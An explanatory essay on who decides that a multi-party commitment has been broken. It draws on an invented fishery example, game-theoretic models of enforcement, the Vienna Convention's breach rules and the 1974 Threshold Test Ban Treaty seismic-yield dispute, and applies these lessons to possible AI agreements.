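# Who Decides That a Multi-Party Commitment Has Been Broken

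## What a finding of breach is and why the choice of judge matters

A multi-party commitment is an agreement in which several states, companies or other bodies promise to do or not do something, on the understanding that the others will do the same. Examples include arms-control treaties, trade agreements and collective-security pacts, and researchers have more recently proposed similar agreements on the development of artificial intelligence. A finding of breach is a decision that a party has not kept its promise. The other parties usually want this decision before they respond, because a response that looks justified to one of them may look like a new violation to another. So negotiators have to settle who decides, on what evidence and by what vote, as well as what the parties promise.

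An invented case helps to keep the pieces apart. Six coastal states, A to F, share a shrinking cod fishery, and each promises to land no more than 10,000 tonnes a year. In the third year A accuses F of landing 14,000. F denies it. The other five have seen different things:

- A has satellite images of F's trawlers working at night in waters where F reported no fishing.
- B has F's port records, which add up to 9,600 tonnes.
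- C accepts that F's boats brought in 14,000 tonnes but thinks they caught the excess by accident, and on C's reading of the agreement accidental catch does not count.
- D hardly fishes and saw nothing.
- E has an informant in F's fisheries ministry who confirms A's figure. E will not name the informant.

All five could be entirely honest and still disagree.

### Detecting, finding facts, determining, responding

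Part of the disagreement comes from treating four separate acts as one. Detecting is noticing a sign that something may be wrong, as A did with its satellite. Finding facts is establishing what happened, without ruling on whether it broke the promise. An example is finding that F landed 14,000 tonnes, of which 4,000 were accidental. Determining a breach is deciding, with authority, that those facts amount to a violation. Responding is what the other parties do next, such as closing their ports to F's boats or abandoning their own limits.

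C's objection concerns only the third act, and no detection technology can settle it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations". It covers inspections of data centres, tracking of AI chips and much else, and reasonably leaves enforcement outside its scope. Even if every mechanism it lists worked perfectly and the parties knew what had happened inside each data centre, they could still disagree about whether the agreement forbade it.

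Different bodies can perform different acts. *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park, 2009) describes how, in the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel of third parties rules on the dispute, and the complaining state may impose trade sanctions if the loser does not comply. A could instead perform all four acts itself. It looks at its images, concludes that F has cheated, and raises its own catch to 14,000 tonnes. But B still has port records that show F within its limit, so B now sees A as the only clear violator.

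### Whose duties a breach affects

How much hangs on the determination depends on the way in which the six states have bound themselves. There are three forms.

In a several commitment, each party answers only for its own conduct. Each state has its own limit of 10,000 tonnes, so only F is in breach for exceeding its limit. A to E must still keep to theirs, unless a clause in the agreement or the general law of treaties on serious breaches releases them.

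In a joint commitment, the parties owe one thing together. Suppose the six had promised that their total landings would not exceed 60,000 tonnes. If the other five land their full shares, F's extra 4,000 tonnes take the total to 64,000 and break the promise of all six. The other five may then reasonably ask what they still have to do.

A joint and several commitment makes each party responsible for both its own share and the total. When F defects, the other five must therefore cut their landings by 800 tonnes each to hold the total at 60,000 tonnes, and then try to recover the loss from F.

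Many promises of restraint are worded as separate commitments but serve a shared purpose. Each state accepts a limit on its own fishing, but it would never have done so if it had expected the others to fish freely. A finding against F formally concerns F alone, but in practice it puts every state's restraint in question, so all six have a reason to want a say in it.

### Two ways to be wrong

In a false finding, the other states decide that F broke its promise when F kept it. They may then abandon an agreement that was working. F also learns that compliance does not protect it, so it has less reason to comply next time. A missed breach is the opposite error, in which F cheats and nobody declares it. The compliant states keep restraining themselves while F takes the gains, believing that they are safe. They lose income if the agreement covers a fishery, and if it covers weapons, they may lose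 their security before they discover the breach.

Evidence is rarely conclusive, so whoever decides has to weigh the risk of a false finding against the risk of missing a breach. Let p be the probability that F broke its promise, X the harm from a false finding, and Y the harm from a missed breach. Declaring a breach has an expected harm of (1 − p)X, and not declaring one has an expected harm of pY, so declaring is better when p is greater than X/(X + Y).

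The harm from each kind of error differs from state to state. A depends on cod, and for A a missed breach might be four times as bad as a false finding, so A should want a declaration once p, the probability that F cheated, passes 20 percent. D hardly fishes but values quiet relations with its neighbours. If a false finding is nine times as bad for D as a missed breach, D should hold out for 90 percent. If both states see the same evidence and conclude that F is 60 percent likely to have cheated, A will vote to declare a breach and D will vote against, though neither has misread the evidence. Negotiators who choose a judge are therefore also choosing a threshold, even if they think they are only looking for someone impartial.

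A false alarm becomes more likely the longer an agreement runs. Suppose a detection method wrongly flags a compliant state in only 5 percent of yearly checks. Six states over ten years make sixty checks. If the errors are independent and nobody cheats, the method will produce three false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is about 95 percent, so an agreement that ends at the first alarm will probably not last the decade.

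### Why a shared verdict helps

No world police force will make F comply, so agreements of this kind have to be self-enforcing. Each party keeps its promise because it expects to lose more from the others' response than it would gain by cheating. That expectation depends on the others responding, and most responses work only when several states make them together. For example, if only A closes its ports to F's boats, they will land their fish at B's.

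Suppose that closing ports hurts F only if at least four of the five states take part. A is convinced that F cheated, and each of the other four has an independent 60 percent chance of being convinced too. The chance that at least three of them are convinced, as A needs, is only about 48 percent. The other convinced states face the same problem, so everyone will probably wait. A public verdict changes the situation even for states it does not persuade, because all five hear it at the same moment and each knows that the others have heard it. B may still trust its own port records but close its ports anyway, because it now expects the others to close theirs.

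The common signal need not come from a judge. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) model a cartel, a group of firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high, in which the signal is the market price and nobody interprets it. They assume that the industry is stable over time and that firms choose only how much to produce, so they cannot punish one suspect separately. They also assume that everything except each firm's own output is public knowledge, including the market price, but that the price is an imperfect guide to conduct because demand also moves and the firms cannot observe it directly. The firms agree on a trigger price, and if the market price drops below it, every firm abandons restraint for a fixed number of periods and then returns to the agreed output. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a drop below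 the trigger more likely, and at equilibrium the added risk exactly offsets the gain.

What makes the model uncomfortable is that, at equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. The low prices come from weak demand, all the firms know this, and they punish one another anyway. They have to. If they forgave low prices whenever they believed everyone had behaved, overproduction would carry no risk and they would all overproduce. The value of the arrangement to a firm is

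V = d/(1 − β) + (g − d)/(1 − β + (β − βᵀ)F)

where g is its profit in a normal period, d its profit during a breakdown, β the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, F the chance that the price falls below the trigger, and T − 1 the length of a breakdown. The first term is what the firm would earn with no agreement at all, and the second is what the agreement adds. Some invented figures give a sense of the cost. With β at 0.9, breakdowns of three periods and a one-in-ten chance of a false trigger, the added value is about a fifth lower than it would be if false triggers never happened.

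The six fishing states could copy this by agreeing that everyone fishes freely for three years if the annual survey of cod stocks falls below a certain level. They would need no judge and would never have to discuss E's informant. But a cold winter that reduced the stocks could suspend the agreement even if no state had broken it, and if F had broken it, F would suffer no more than the states that had kept their word. A response directed at F alone would require somebody to find that F was in breach.

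Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled a judge who names who has cheated but has no power to enforce his decisions. They were inspired by the law merchant, the commercial code that private judges are said to have applied to traders in medieval Europe. In the model, two traders who deal honestly earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner takes a loss. If both cheat, both get nothing. No two traders ever meet twice, and nobody outside a deal can see what happened in it. Without a judge, everyone cheats every time, because a trader's next partner cannot find out that he has cheated before. With a judge, a trader can pay a fee Q before a deal to ask whether his partner has unpaid judgments. If he has asked and his partner then cheats him, he can complain at a cost C, and the judge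 awards damages J. Paying the damages is voluntary, but the judge records who has not paid, and honest traders refuse to deal with them.

This system sustains honest trade if and only if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

where δ is the weight a trader puts on his next deal and f(J) is what it really costs him to hand over J, including whatever value is lost in the transfer. The right-hand side means that damages must be large enough to wipe out the gain from cheating and to make a complaint worth the trouble. The left-hand side is a ceiling: the damages must cost the loser less than his future in the market is worth, or he will walk away without paying. The range can be surprisingly wide. In one of their examples cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, a query eats up a third of the profit from an honest deal, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of anything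 transferred is lost on the way. Honesty still holds if δ is at least 0.9.

Two assumptions matter when applying this model to treaties. The first is that the judge always discovers the truth and reports it honestly, so he never makes a false finding or misses a breach. Milgrom and colleagues relax the honesty assumption and show that the system can survive a judge who extorts money from traders with clean records by threatening to damage those records. They concede that their preliminary work suggests a judge who takes bribes to hide a real unpaid judgment is a harder problem. The second assumption is that the traders are strangers, who lack a record of each other's past conduct, whereas six states that deal with one another every year have five conflicting records.

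The history is also in dispute. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, re-examined the medieval fairs that the model draws on and found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. This doesn't affect the model's algebra, but it removes what looked like a real example of a judge who had no power to enforce his rulings.

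Later work on trade does not assume a perfect judge. In Park's model, each of two countries can hide trade barriers, and each receives only an imprecise, private signal of what the other is doing. Without a third party, each must decide alone when to start a punishment, and the punishment's length must be set so that neither country gains by misreporting what it saw. If a third party announces its own opinion, the countries can use punishments of any length, including short ones aimed at only one side, and can therefore cooperate more closely. The third party does not need better information than the countries have, because the gain comes from its opinion being public. Park's numerical comparison suggests, however, that the gain is likely to be significant only when the signals are fairly accurate.

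Park gives two reasons why the states can't just tell one another what they saw. A state that has not suffered from a violation has little wish to accuse a neighbour of one, and D is in this position. States also rarely pay each other compensation, so an accusation has to be backed by tariffs, and the accuser's own interest in the tariffs casts doubt on the accusation.

Beshkar (2010), in *Trade skirmishes safeguards*, reaches a similar result for a panel that is sometimes wrong and cannot enforce its rulings. He studies the emergency protection that a government may give to a struggling industry. Governments need less patience to keep to the agreement when others may retaliate only after the panel has ruled against the measure than when anyone may retaliate at once. He adds that fewer trade fights do not necessarily leave the governments better off. He also asks which way a panel should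 lean to maximise the joint welfare of the two governments, as they themselves measure it. An accurate panel should favour the government that imposed the measure, and an inaccurate one should favour the complainant. It would be unwise to apply that answer to arms or AI, where the costs are different, but it suggests that the parties should not always want a panel to be strictly neutral between wrongly finding a breach and wrongly missing one.

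D does not catch the fish, so it needs some other reason to close its ports. Johns (2012) argues in *Courts as Coordinators* that states with no stake in a dispute help enforce the ruling so that they can profitably use the court themselves later. In her account, the court secures this help by coordinating states, although it neither binds them nor uncovers private information.

A stronger judge is not necessarily better. *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* argues that self-enforcement and coercion by third parties, including binding arbitration and international courts, may work against each other in many agreements, and that the best mix depends on each agreement's goals and setting.

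### What a designer has to settle

The six fishing states could have avoided most of their quarrel by answering six questions before fishing began. States drafting an AI treaty face the same questions, as do AI developers who want to jointly slow or pause their most advanced work.

1. What counts as a breach? The states never said whether accidental catch was part of the 10,000 tonnes.
2. Who decides that one has occurred: each state for itself, all of them together, or an outsider?
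3. How does the decider establish the facts, when the evidence includes one state's satellite images and another's anonymous informant?
4. What part may F take? It could see the evidence, answer it, or even vote.
5. How many votes does a finding need, and can any single state block it?
6. How long may the decision take, what may the others do in the meantime, and how can they undo a finding that turns out to be mistaken?

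## How to define a breach

The fishing agreement set a limit of 10,000 tonnes for each of the six states but did not say what counted towards it. A drafter who wants to do better has roughly three options: a numerical limit with clear rules for counting, a list of forbidden acts (such as fishing at night or within five miles of a spawning ground), or a general standard (such as a ban on fishing in a way that endangers the stock). The choice affects how often the parties will quarrel over whether a breach occurred, how easily a party can get round the text, and how fast the text goes out of date.

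### Numbers, lists and standards

A numerical limit makes breach a matter of measurement. This helps if the parties can measure well, but if they can't, they will argue about the instruments instead. A numerical limit is also easy to evade, because a party can stay just below it or move the activity into a category it doesn't cover. For example, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons but didn't cover other nuclear explosions. The two governments had to write a second treaty in 1976 to stop either of them from exceeding the limit and calling the explosion industrial.

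A numerical limit can also become less restrictive over time. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) point out in *The Politics of Verification* that missiles became more accurate and weapons designers got better at extrapolating from small tests to large bombs. Large tests therefore mattered less, and the limit constrained the two countries less and less without anyone having to break it.

If a commitment lists forbidden acts, the parties only need to establish whether one happened, which is usually easier than establishing how big it was. But any act missing from the list is allowed. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, so the testing states complied by testing underground. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reports that the treaty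 removed a major environmental hazard but the amount of testing did not decline.

A general standard leaves fewer gaps. A rule against endangering the fish stock would cover a new kind of net that nobody had thought of when the states signed. But whoever applies the standard makes most of the decision, as with "armed attack" in the United Nations Charter, and the parties can't be sure in advance what that decision will be.

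The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 692nd meeting* (1963) covers a debate among the jurists drafting the UN's rules on treaties over how to define a violation serious enough to release the other parties. The draft before them gave several examples. Grigory Tunkin found these arbitrary and wanted a general formula, which he thought would be less precise but a better guide. Herbert Briggs objected that one part of the draft was already so general that almost any breach would qualify. Alfred Verdross denied that any objective criterion existed. He said it was virtually impossible to tell which articles of a treaty on consular relations were the important ones. Mustafa Yasseen supported the distinction between serious and trivial breaches but conceded that it was relative, since a rule might matter greatly to one party and much less to another.

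Drafters can combine a numerical limit with a general standard. The fishing states might use 10,000 tonnes to decide when an inquiry opens and "endangers the stock" to decide how serious the excess was. They would then have to say whether a state that stayed under 10,000 tonnes could still breach the standard. Allowing this would mean that states could no longer be sure of complying by staying under the limit, but ruling it out would mean that fishing below the limit was never a breach, even if it endangered the stock.

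### Material breach

Where a treaty between states has no definition of its own, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) supplies one. Article 60(3) defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to accomplishing the treaty's object or purpose. A material breach can entitle other parties to suspend or end the treaty.

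Gerald Fitzmaurice, who prepared the earlier proposals, wrote of a "fundamental" breach, one that went to the root of the treaty relationship and put its continued value in doubt. His successor, Waldock (1963), in *Second report on the law of treaties*, preferred "material" because he thought "fundamental" was too strict. Readers might take it to cover only provisions touching the treaty's central purpose. A clause on compulsory arbitration has nothing to do with the central purpose of a fisheries agreement, for example, but a state might have refused to sign without it.

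His draft named three kinds of material breach:

- repudiating the treaty;
- a breach so substantial that it amounted to setting aside a provision the parties had treated as a condition of the deal;
- refusing to submit to arbitration or court proceedings that the treaty required, or refusing to accept the result.

Waldock used reservations, the opt-outs that states attach when they join a treaty, to identify which provisions the parties had treated as conditions. If the parties had forbidden opt-outs from a provision, they presumably thought it indispensable. If the treaty was silent on opt-outs, the test was whether failing to perform the provision was compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Shabtai Rosenne pointed out at the International Law Commission that the test fails for treaties between two states. Opt-outs are impossible in such treaties, so every provision would count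 as important and every breach as material.

The final text of Article 60(3) omits both the link to reservations and the requirement that the breach be substantial. On a literal reading, only the importance of the provision counts, so if the 10,000-tonne limit is essential to the fishing agreement, a state that lands 10,001 tonnes has committed a material breach. Drafters who want small excesses to have small consequences need to write that into their agreement. They should also state whether refusing an inspection is a material breach. Waldock's reasoning about arbitration suggests that it often should be, but under the final text someone would have to decide that the inspection clause was "essential".

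### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set a very clear limit, but the two parties spent most of the 1980s disputing whether one of them had exceeded it.

The treaty's 150-kiloton limit was a political compromise. A member of one of the negotiating delegations recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegation put off the question of the limit until the two leaders met. According to van der Vink and Paine, the director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Kissinger raised the offer to 150, because he had learned overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. They think the US most likely settled on 150 because it would hardly disturb the American weapons programme. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored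 compliance with any of the three limits.

Designers can't predict exactly how large a nuclear explosion will be, so the two governments also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. It covered accidents in the tests but not errors in the other side's measurements, which later caused the trouble.

Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, although both promised to respect the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment traced their legal duty to a rule that a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending. The duty to observe a precise limit therefore rested on a general standard, and a lawyer could have argued that a single test of 155 kilotons did not defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

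### Reading a yield from a seismic wave

The United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites, so it estimated each yield from the waves that reached distant seismic stations. The first waves to arrive are P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth as sound travels through air. For each station, seismologists took the largest amplitude A in the first few seconds, divided it by the period T of the wave, and added a correction C for distance:

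m = log₁₀(A/T) + C

They averaged this magnitude m over many stations and then converted it to a yield Y, in kilotons, with a formula of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The constants a and b came from explosions whose yields the Americans knew, mostly their own tests in Nevada but also some French tests in the Sahara.

Nevada is a poor model for the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock beneath the Kazakh site is old, cold and solid, so it transmits the wave strongly. The same bomb would therefore produce a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. The difference is about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units, based on comparisons with surface waves, which mostly bypass the mantle.

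This sounds small, but the scale is logarithmic. Suppose that magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, so that b is 0.75, and take 0.35 as the bias. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons will get

150 × 10^(0.35/0.75) ≈ 440 kilotons

The Americans had already seen this kind of error on their own territory. In 1965 they exploded a device with an announced yield of 80 kilotons on an Alaskan island, where the mantle is also cooler than Nevada's. The Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

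Even with a perfect correction for the rock, some random error would remain. Officials described the American method as accurate to within a factor of two, with 95 percent confidence. A test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would then produce a reading between 75 and 300 kilotons 95 percent of the time, and a reading above the limit half the time. A country that conducted ten such tests, all legal, would have a 99.9 percent chance of at least one reading above the limit.

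A government that knows its rival systematically underestimates its tests can exploit that error every time. It can't exploit random error, because the next reading may just as easily be too high. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test had about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. The chance of this happening in three such tests in a row was about one in 64,000.

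### "Likely" violations

When the two countries began to observe the 150-kiloton limit in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored nuclear tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the claim. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre needed to correct its yield estimates for the rock. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data indicated, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

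With only half the correction applied, and on the same assumptions as before, a legal test of 150 kilotons would still be estimated at about 257, and any Soviet test above roughly 88 kilotons would on average appear to break the treaty. The panel had in effect decided that a false accusation was less harmful than a missed violation. That may have been the right choice for an intelligence service, but officials then used the panel's estimates to make public accusations, for which the balance of harms is different.

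From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly reported "likely" Soviet violations. The government increased the correction several times on the advice of later panels, but the President's March 1987 report still included the charge.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* supported the charge, arguing that the suspicious tests showed a pattern of violation because most came from one area, the Shagan River site in Kazakhstan. It claimed that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and had made tests of about 300 kilotons legal by changing the calculation. But a geological bias would also produce a cluster of high readings at one site. The Alaskan explosion had exposed that problem nine years before the treaty existed, so it is hard to believe that someone invented the correction for diplomatic convenience.

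The statistical evidence also favoured compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. All were within the scatter expected if every test had been legal, and the same methods put about the same number of American tests above the limit. Van der Vink directed that study, so it and his later article are not independent of each other. But Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed neglected geology for "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating". Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, told the Senate the same year that the Soviet tests looked consistent with the limit. The readings therefore gave no good reason to call a violation likely, although this evidence does not prove that every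 Soviet test was below 150 kilotons.

Some officials seem to have reasoned differently. In 1988 a congressional committee asked the director of the arms control agency to explain the finding. He replied that the United States called a violation likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. By that reasoning, a party can be guilty because its accuser's instruments are poor. The treaty did not rule this out, because it had no rule on who had to prove what.

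The treaty included a remedy for the measurement problem, but it was due only on ratification. A protocol required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, which would have let the other side calibrate its formula. The US Senate held back from ratifying, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The data that might have settled their doubts did not arrive until June 1988. Even then, the treaty gave neither side a way to check independently that the other's figures were true.

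### The 1988 joint experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. The administration claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3. Near 150 kilotons, however, an error of one metre in the assumed distance to the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

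In 1988 the two governments agreed that each would measure one explosion at the other's test site. Van der Vink and Paine, citing press reports, write that CORRTEX measured the American bomb at the Nevada test at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, using the kind of method Washington had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department announced that the test conformed to the treaty, and the chief American negotiator said that neither side had a problem with it.

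He was probably right, since a reading of 163 for a true yield of 140 is well within a factor of 1.3. But the American government was now asking for the same allowance for measurement error that it had refused to give Soviet tests with readings above the limit.

The experiment also gave each side a measurement at the other's site to check its seismic formula against. In February 1990 the Bush administration's report to Congress dropped the word "likely" and referred only to what "past evidence suggested". The Senate consented to ratification that September, with a new protocol on verification. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the protocol provided for seismic and on-site yield measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and the parties also shared data on the geology of their test areas. It is hard to say how much of this the experiment caused,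 because the Cold War was ending at the same time. But the experiment at least made it difficult to keep treating any reading above 150 kilotons as proof of cheating.

### Margins, methods and updates

First, the treaty lacked a margin above the limit within which a reading brings no accusation. Less accurate measurements need a wider margin. The table gives margins for a limit of 150 kilotons at three levels of accuracy, each set so that a legal test at exactly 150 kilotons would give a reading above the margin only one time in 40. Officials claimed the existing method was accurate to within a factor of 2. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that accuracy could reach a factor of about 1.5 if analysts combined several kinds of seismic wave, and 1.3 if the parties also calibrated the Soviet site.

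| Error factor (95% confidence) | Reading that triggers an accusation | True yield that would trigger one 39 times in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 kt | 600 kt |
| 1.5 | 225 kt | 338 kt |
| 1.3 | 195 kt | 254 kt |

With the crudest method, the parties would have to tolerate a good deal of cheating on any single test to protect an honest party from a false accusation. Better measurement greatly reduces the amount they must tolerate, and it may be more useful than a lower limit.

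Random error reduces the danger that governments will treat a published margin as the new limit. Suppose the error factor is 2, the margin is 300 kilotons, and a government decides to test at 200. Each test has about a 13 percent chance of reading above 300, so the chance of at least one accusation over ten tests is about 74 percent. For a government that conducts ten tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, the chance is about 22 percent, which is still too high to treat one reading as conclusive. It would be better to let one high reading open an inquiry and to base any finding on the whole series.

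A margin doesn't help against systematic error, so the parties also need an agreed method. They should settle the formula, the corrections and the instruments before the limit takes effect, and test them on cases where everyone knows the answer. They should also decide which reading counts when two accepted instruments disagree, as they did in Nevada. The fishing states have the same problem on a smaller scale. If B's port records give the weight of gutted fish and A estimates the weight of whole fish, both figures could be correct, so the agreement needs a conversion factor.

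A treaty could also require a party to explain a high reading. When the Carter administration protested, the Soviets denied the charge, and neither side had to do anything more. The treaty could have required the accused party to release specified data within a fixed time, such as the geology of the site and the yield of an earlier test. A duty merely to reply would achieve little, because a party that had cheated could still reply. The other side has to be able to check the data, and governments may resist releasing them if they would reveal a weapon's design.

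Lastly, someone has to keep the definition of a breach up to date. One kind of update is a change to the measuring formula. In the Threshold Test Ban dispute, a U.S. panel made this change alone in 1977. Critics at home could therefore call it a concession to Moscow, and the Soviets had no say in the corrected formula, which still made legal tests look illegal. A joint technical body would have been better placed to revise it.

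The limit itself can also change. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that a future treaty could begin with a limit of 10 kilotons and a monitoring network designed to work down to 1 or 2 kilotons. Periodic reviews could then lower the limit as experience with the network grew. A provision like this is probably necessary wherever technology changes quickly, as with limits on the computing power used to train AI models or the capability thresholds that AI developers set for themselves.

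If changes need the consent of every party, a party that profits from the outdated text can block them. Suppose that F finds a way to catch mostly spawning fish, so that 9,900 tonnes now does as much damage to the stock as 14,000 did before. The other five propose a lower limit, and F refuses. F has committed no breach and can carry on. The others must accept this, leave the agreement, or rely on a general standard if the agreement includes one. F could also trade its consent for a concession elsewhere.

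The accused party doesn't always want to block a revision, though. In 1977 the Soviet Union would have gained from a larger correction, and the accuser controlled the formula. So a sensible rule would prevent either side in a live dispute from blocking a technical revision. A change to the limit itself should apply only to later conduct, or a majority could retroactively make last year's lawful catch a violation. The drafters also need to decide what happens if the parties can't agree on a new number. If the limit simply expires, F may be better off than before. If it tightens automatically by a set amount each year until the parties agree otherwise, F has a reason to negotiate.

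## Who decides that a breach has occurred

Once the parties have defined a breach, someone has to apply the definition to a particular case. If a treaty doesn't say who, and many don't, each party decides for itself whether another has broken its promise, and bears the consequences if it is wrong.

### Each party at its own risk

International law allows a state to answer another state's breach with a countermeasure, such as freezing its assets, that would otherwise be illegal. Nobody has to approve the measure beforehand. But the International Law Commission (2001), in its commentary on the rules of state responsibility, warns that a state taking a countermeasure "acts at its peril". If there was no breach, the retaliating state has itself broken the law, even if it sincerely believed there was one.

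An arbitration between the United States and France had left some doubt about this. In 1978 France refused to let Pan Am passengers bound for Paris switch to a smaller plane in London, and the United States threatened to stop Air France from flying to Los Angeles. The tribunal remarked that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation". The International Law Commission rejects reading this as permission to act on any honest belief that a breach has occurred, because the tribunal went on to find that France was actually in breach.

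In 2011 the International Court of Justice ruled that Greece had broken a 1995 promise not to obstruct its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, from joining international organisations under a provisional name. Greece had objected to the country's admission to NATO in 2008 and, when sued, argued that its neighbour had broken the agreement first. Voulgaris (2019), in *Materials on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties 2012-2019*, reproduces the key passages of the judgment. The Court found only one earlier breach, the display of a forbidden symbol, which had stopped in 2004. It did not count this as a material breach, and it saw no proof that Greece's objection was a response to it. The Court declared that Greece had broken its promise but ordered nothing further, and the neighbour did not join NATO until 2020, after changing its name. If no court has jurisdiction over a dispute,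 a state that retaliates wrongly may never face a ruling.

Countermeasures also have limits that matter greatly in multi-party agreements. They must be proportionate, avoid force and be reversible as far as possible, and the state taking them must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. They must also target only the state in breach. When A raised its own catch to 14,000 tonnes in response to F, it took fish that B, C, D and E were also relying on, so it broke its promise to those four even if F had cheated. Closing its ports to F's boats would have been easier to defend. A state that wants to drop a restraint that benefits everyone has to rely on the law of treaties instead.

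### What Article 60(2) allows

Under Article 60(2) of the Vienna Convention, the other parties to a multilateral treaty can respond to a material breach in three ways:

- If all the other parties agree, they may suspend or end the treaty, either with the state in breach or among everyone.
- A party "specially affected" by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the state in breach.
- Any other party may suspend its own obligations towards everyone, but only if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others.

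A state acting alone can therefore suspend the treaty but not end it. Waldock's 1963 draft would have let any party end its treaty relations with the state in breach, whether or not the breach specially affected it. A party could also have left the treaty if the breach defeated the treaty's purpose among the remaining parties, which he thought might happen if a key state defaulted. He considered letting a two-thirds majority expel the offender but decided this was unnecessary, since each party could end its own relations with the offender. The final text removed most of that individual power without adding expulsion by a majority. If a treaty has no expulsion clause, expelling the offender now requires the agreement of all the other parties.

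These rules would not help the fishing states much. Unanimity is unlikely: with A convinced and the other four each 60 percent likely to be, as before, all five will agree only 13 percent of the time. A depends on cod and might count as specially affected, but it cannot in practice suspend its limit towards F alone, because any extra fish it catches come out of everyone's stock. As for the third option, an extra 4,000 tonnes in a fishery of 60,000 would probably not radically change everyone's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example of such a change, since a state that has given up a weapon is in serious danger if even one rival secretly keeps it.

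Article 60(2) limits what a state may do about a breach, but each state still judges whether one has occurred. The number of states that must agree affects which kind of error is more likely. Suppose that each of the five has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that an innocent F cheated, and an 80 percent chance of recognising a real violation. If any one of them may act alone, an innocent F has a 41 percent chance of facing at least one suspension, but a guilty F almost never escapes. If all five must agree, they reach a false finding only once in 100,000 cases when F is innocent, but they miss about two in three real violations. These figures assume that the five err independently. If they share intelligence, requiring all five to agree would protect F less than calculated here.

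The parties can replace these rules with their own, because Article 60 does not override any provision in the treaty that deals with breach. It also contains an exception for humanitarian treaties. If one state mistreats its prisoners, for example, the other may not respond by suspending the rules that protect the prisoners it holds.

### Notice, objection and conciliation

The lawyers who prepared the Convention were uneasy about letting states judge their own complaints. Waldock observed that in most past cases the state denouncing a treaty had already decided to leave for other reasons and had alleged a violation as a respectable pretext. His predecessor, Fitzmaurice, had proposed that if the accused state contested the charge, the accuser would have to offer to take it to an independent tribunal. The accuser could end the treaty only if the accused state had ignored the charge or declined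 the offer.

In the International Law Commission's debate of 1963, Briggs wanted to let a state suspend a treaty only until a court had ruled on the alleged breach. Abdul Tabibi blamed the whole difficulty on the lack of any machinery for determining breaches. But Yasseen explained that governments would resist a compulsory court because international law was much vaguer than domestic law, so a state that accepted a court's authority in advance could not know what rules it would apply. He still thought the Commission should write the rules, since waiting for governments to accept a court might delay the law's development.

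Articles 65 and 66 set out the eventual compromise, a procedure in which nobody gives a binding ruling on an ordinary breach. A party that wants to suspend or end the treaty must notify the others in writing of what it intends to do and why. It must give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If someone does, the parties must seek a solution through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or another peaceful method. If they find none within twelve months, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to begin conciliation. Each side appoints two conciliators, and the four choose a chair. This commission reports within a year, but its conclusions, including those about the facts, are only recommendations.

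If F objects at the end of the three months and every later stage takes its full time, the report comes about 31 months after the original notice. F's objection is enough to start this process, and F could fish through two more seasons before the report comes.

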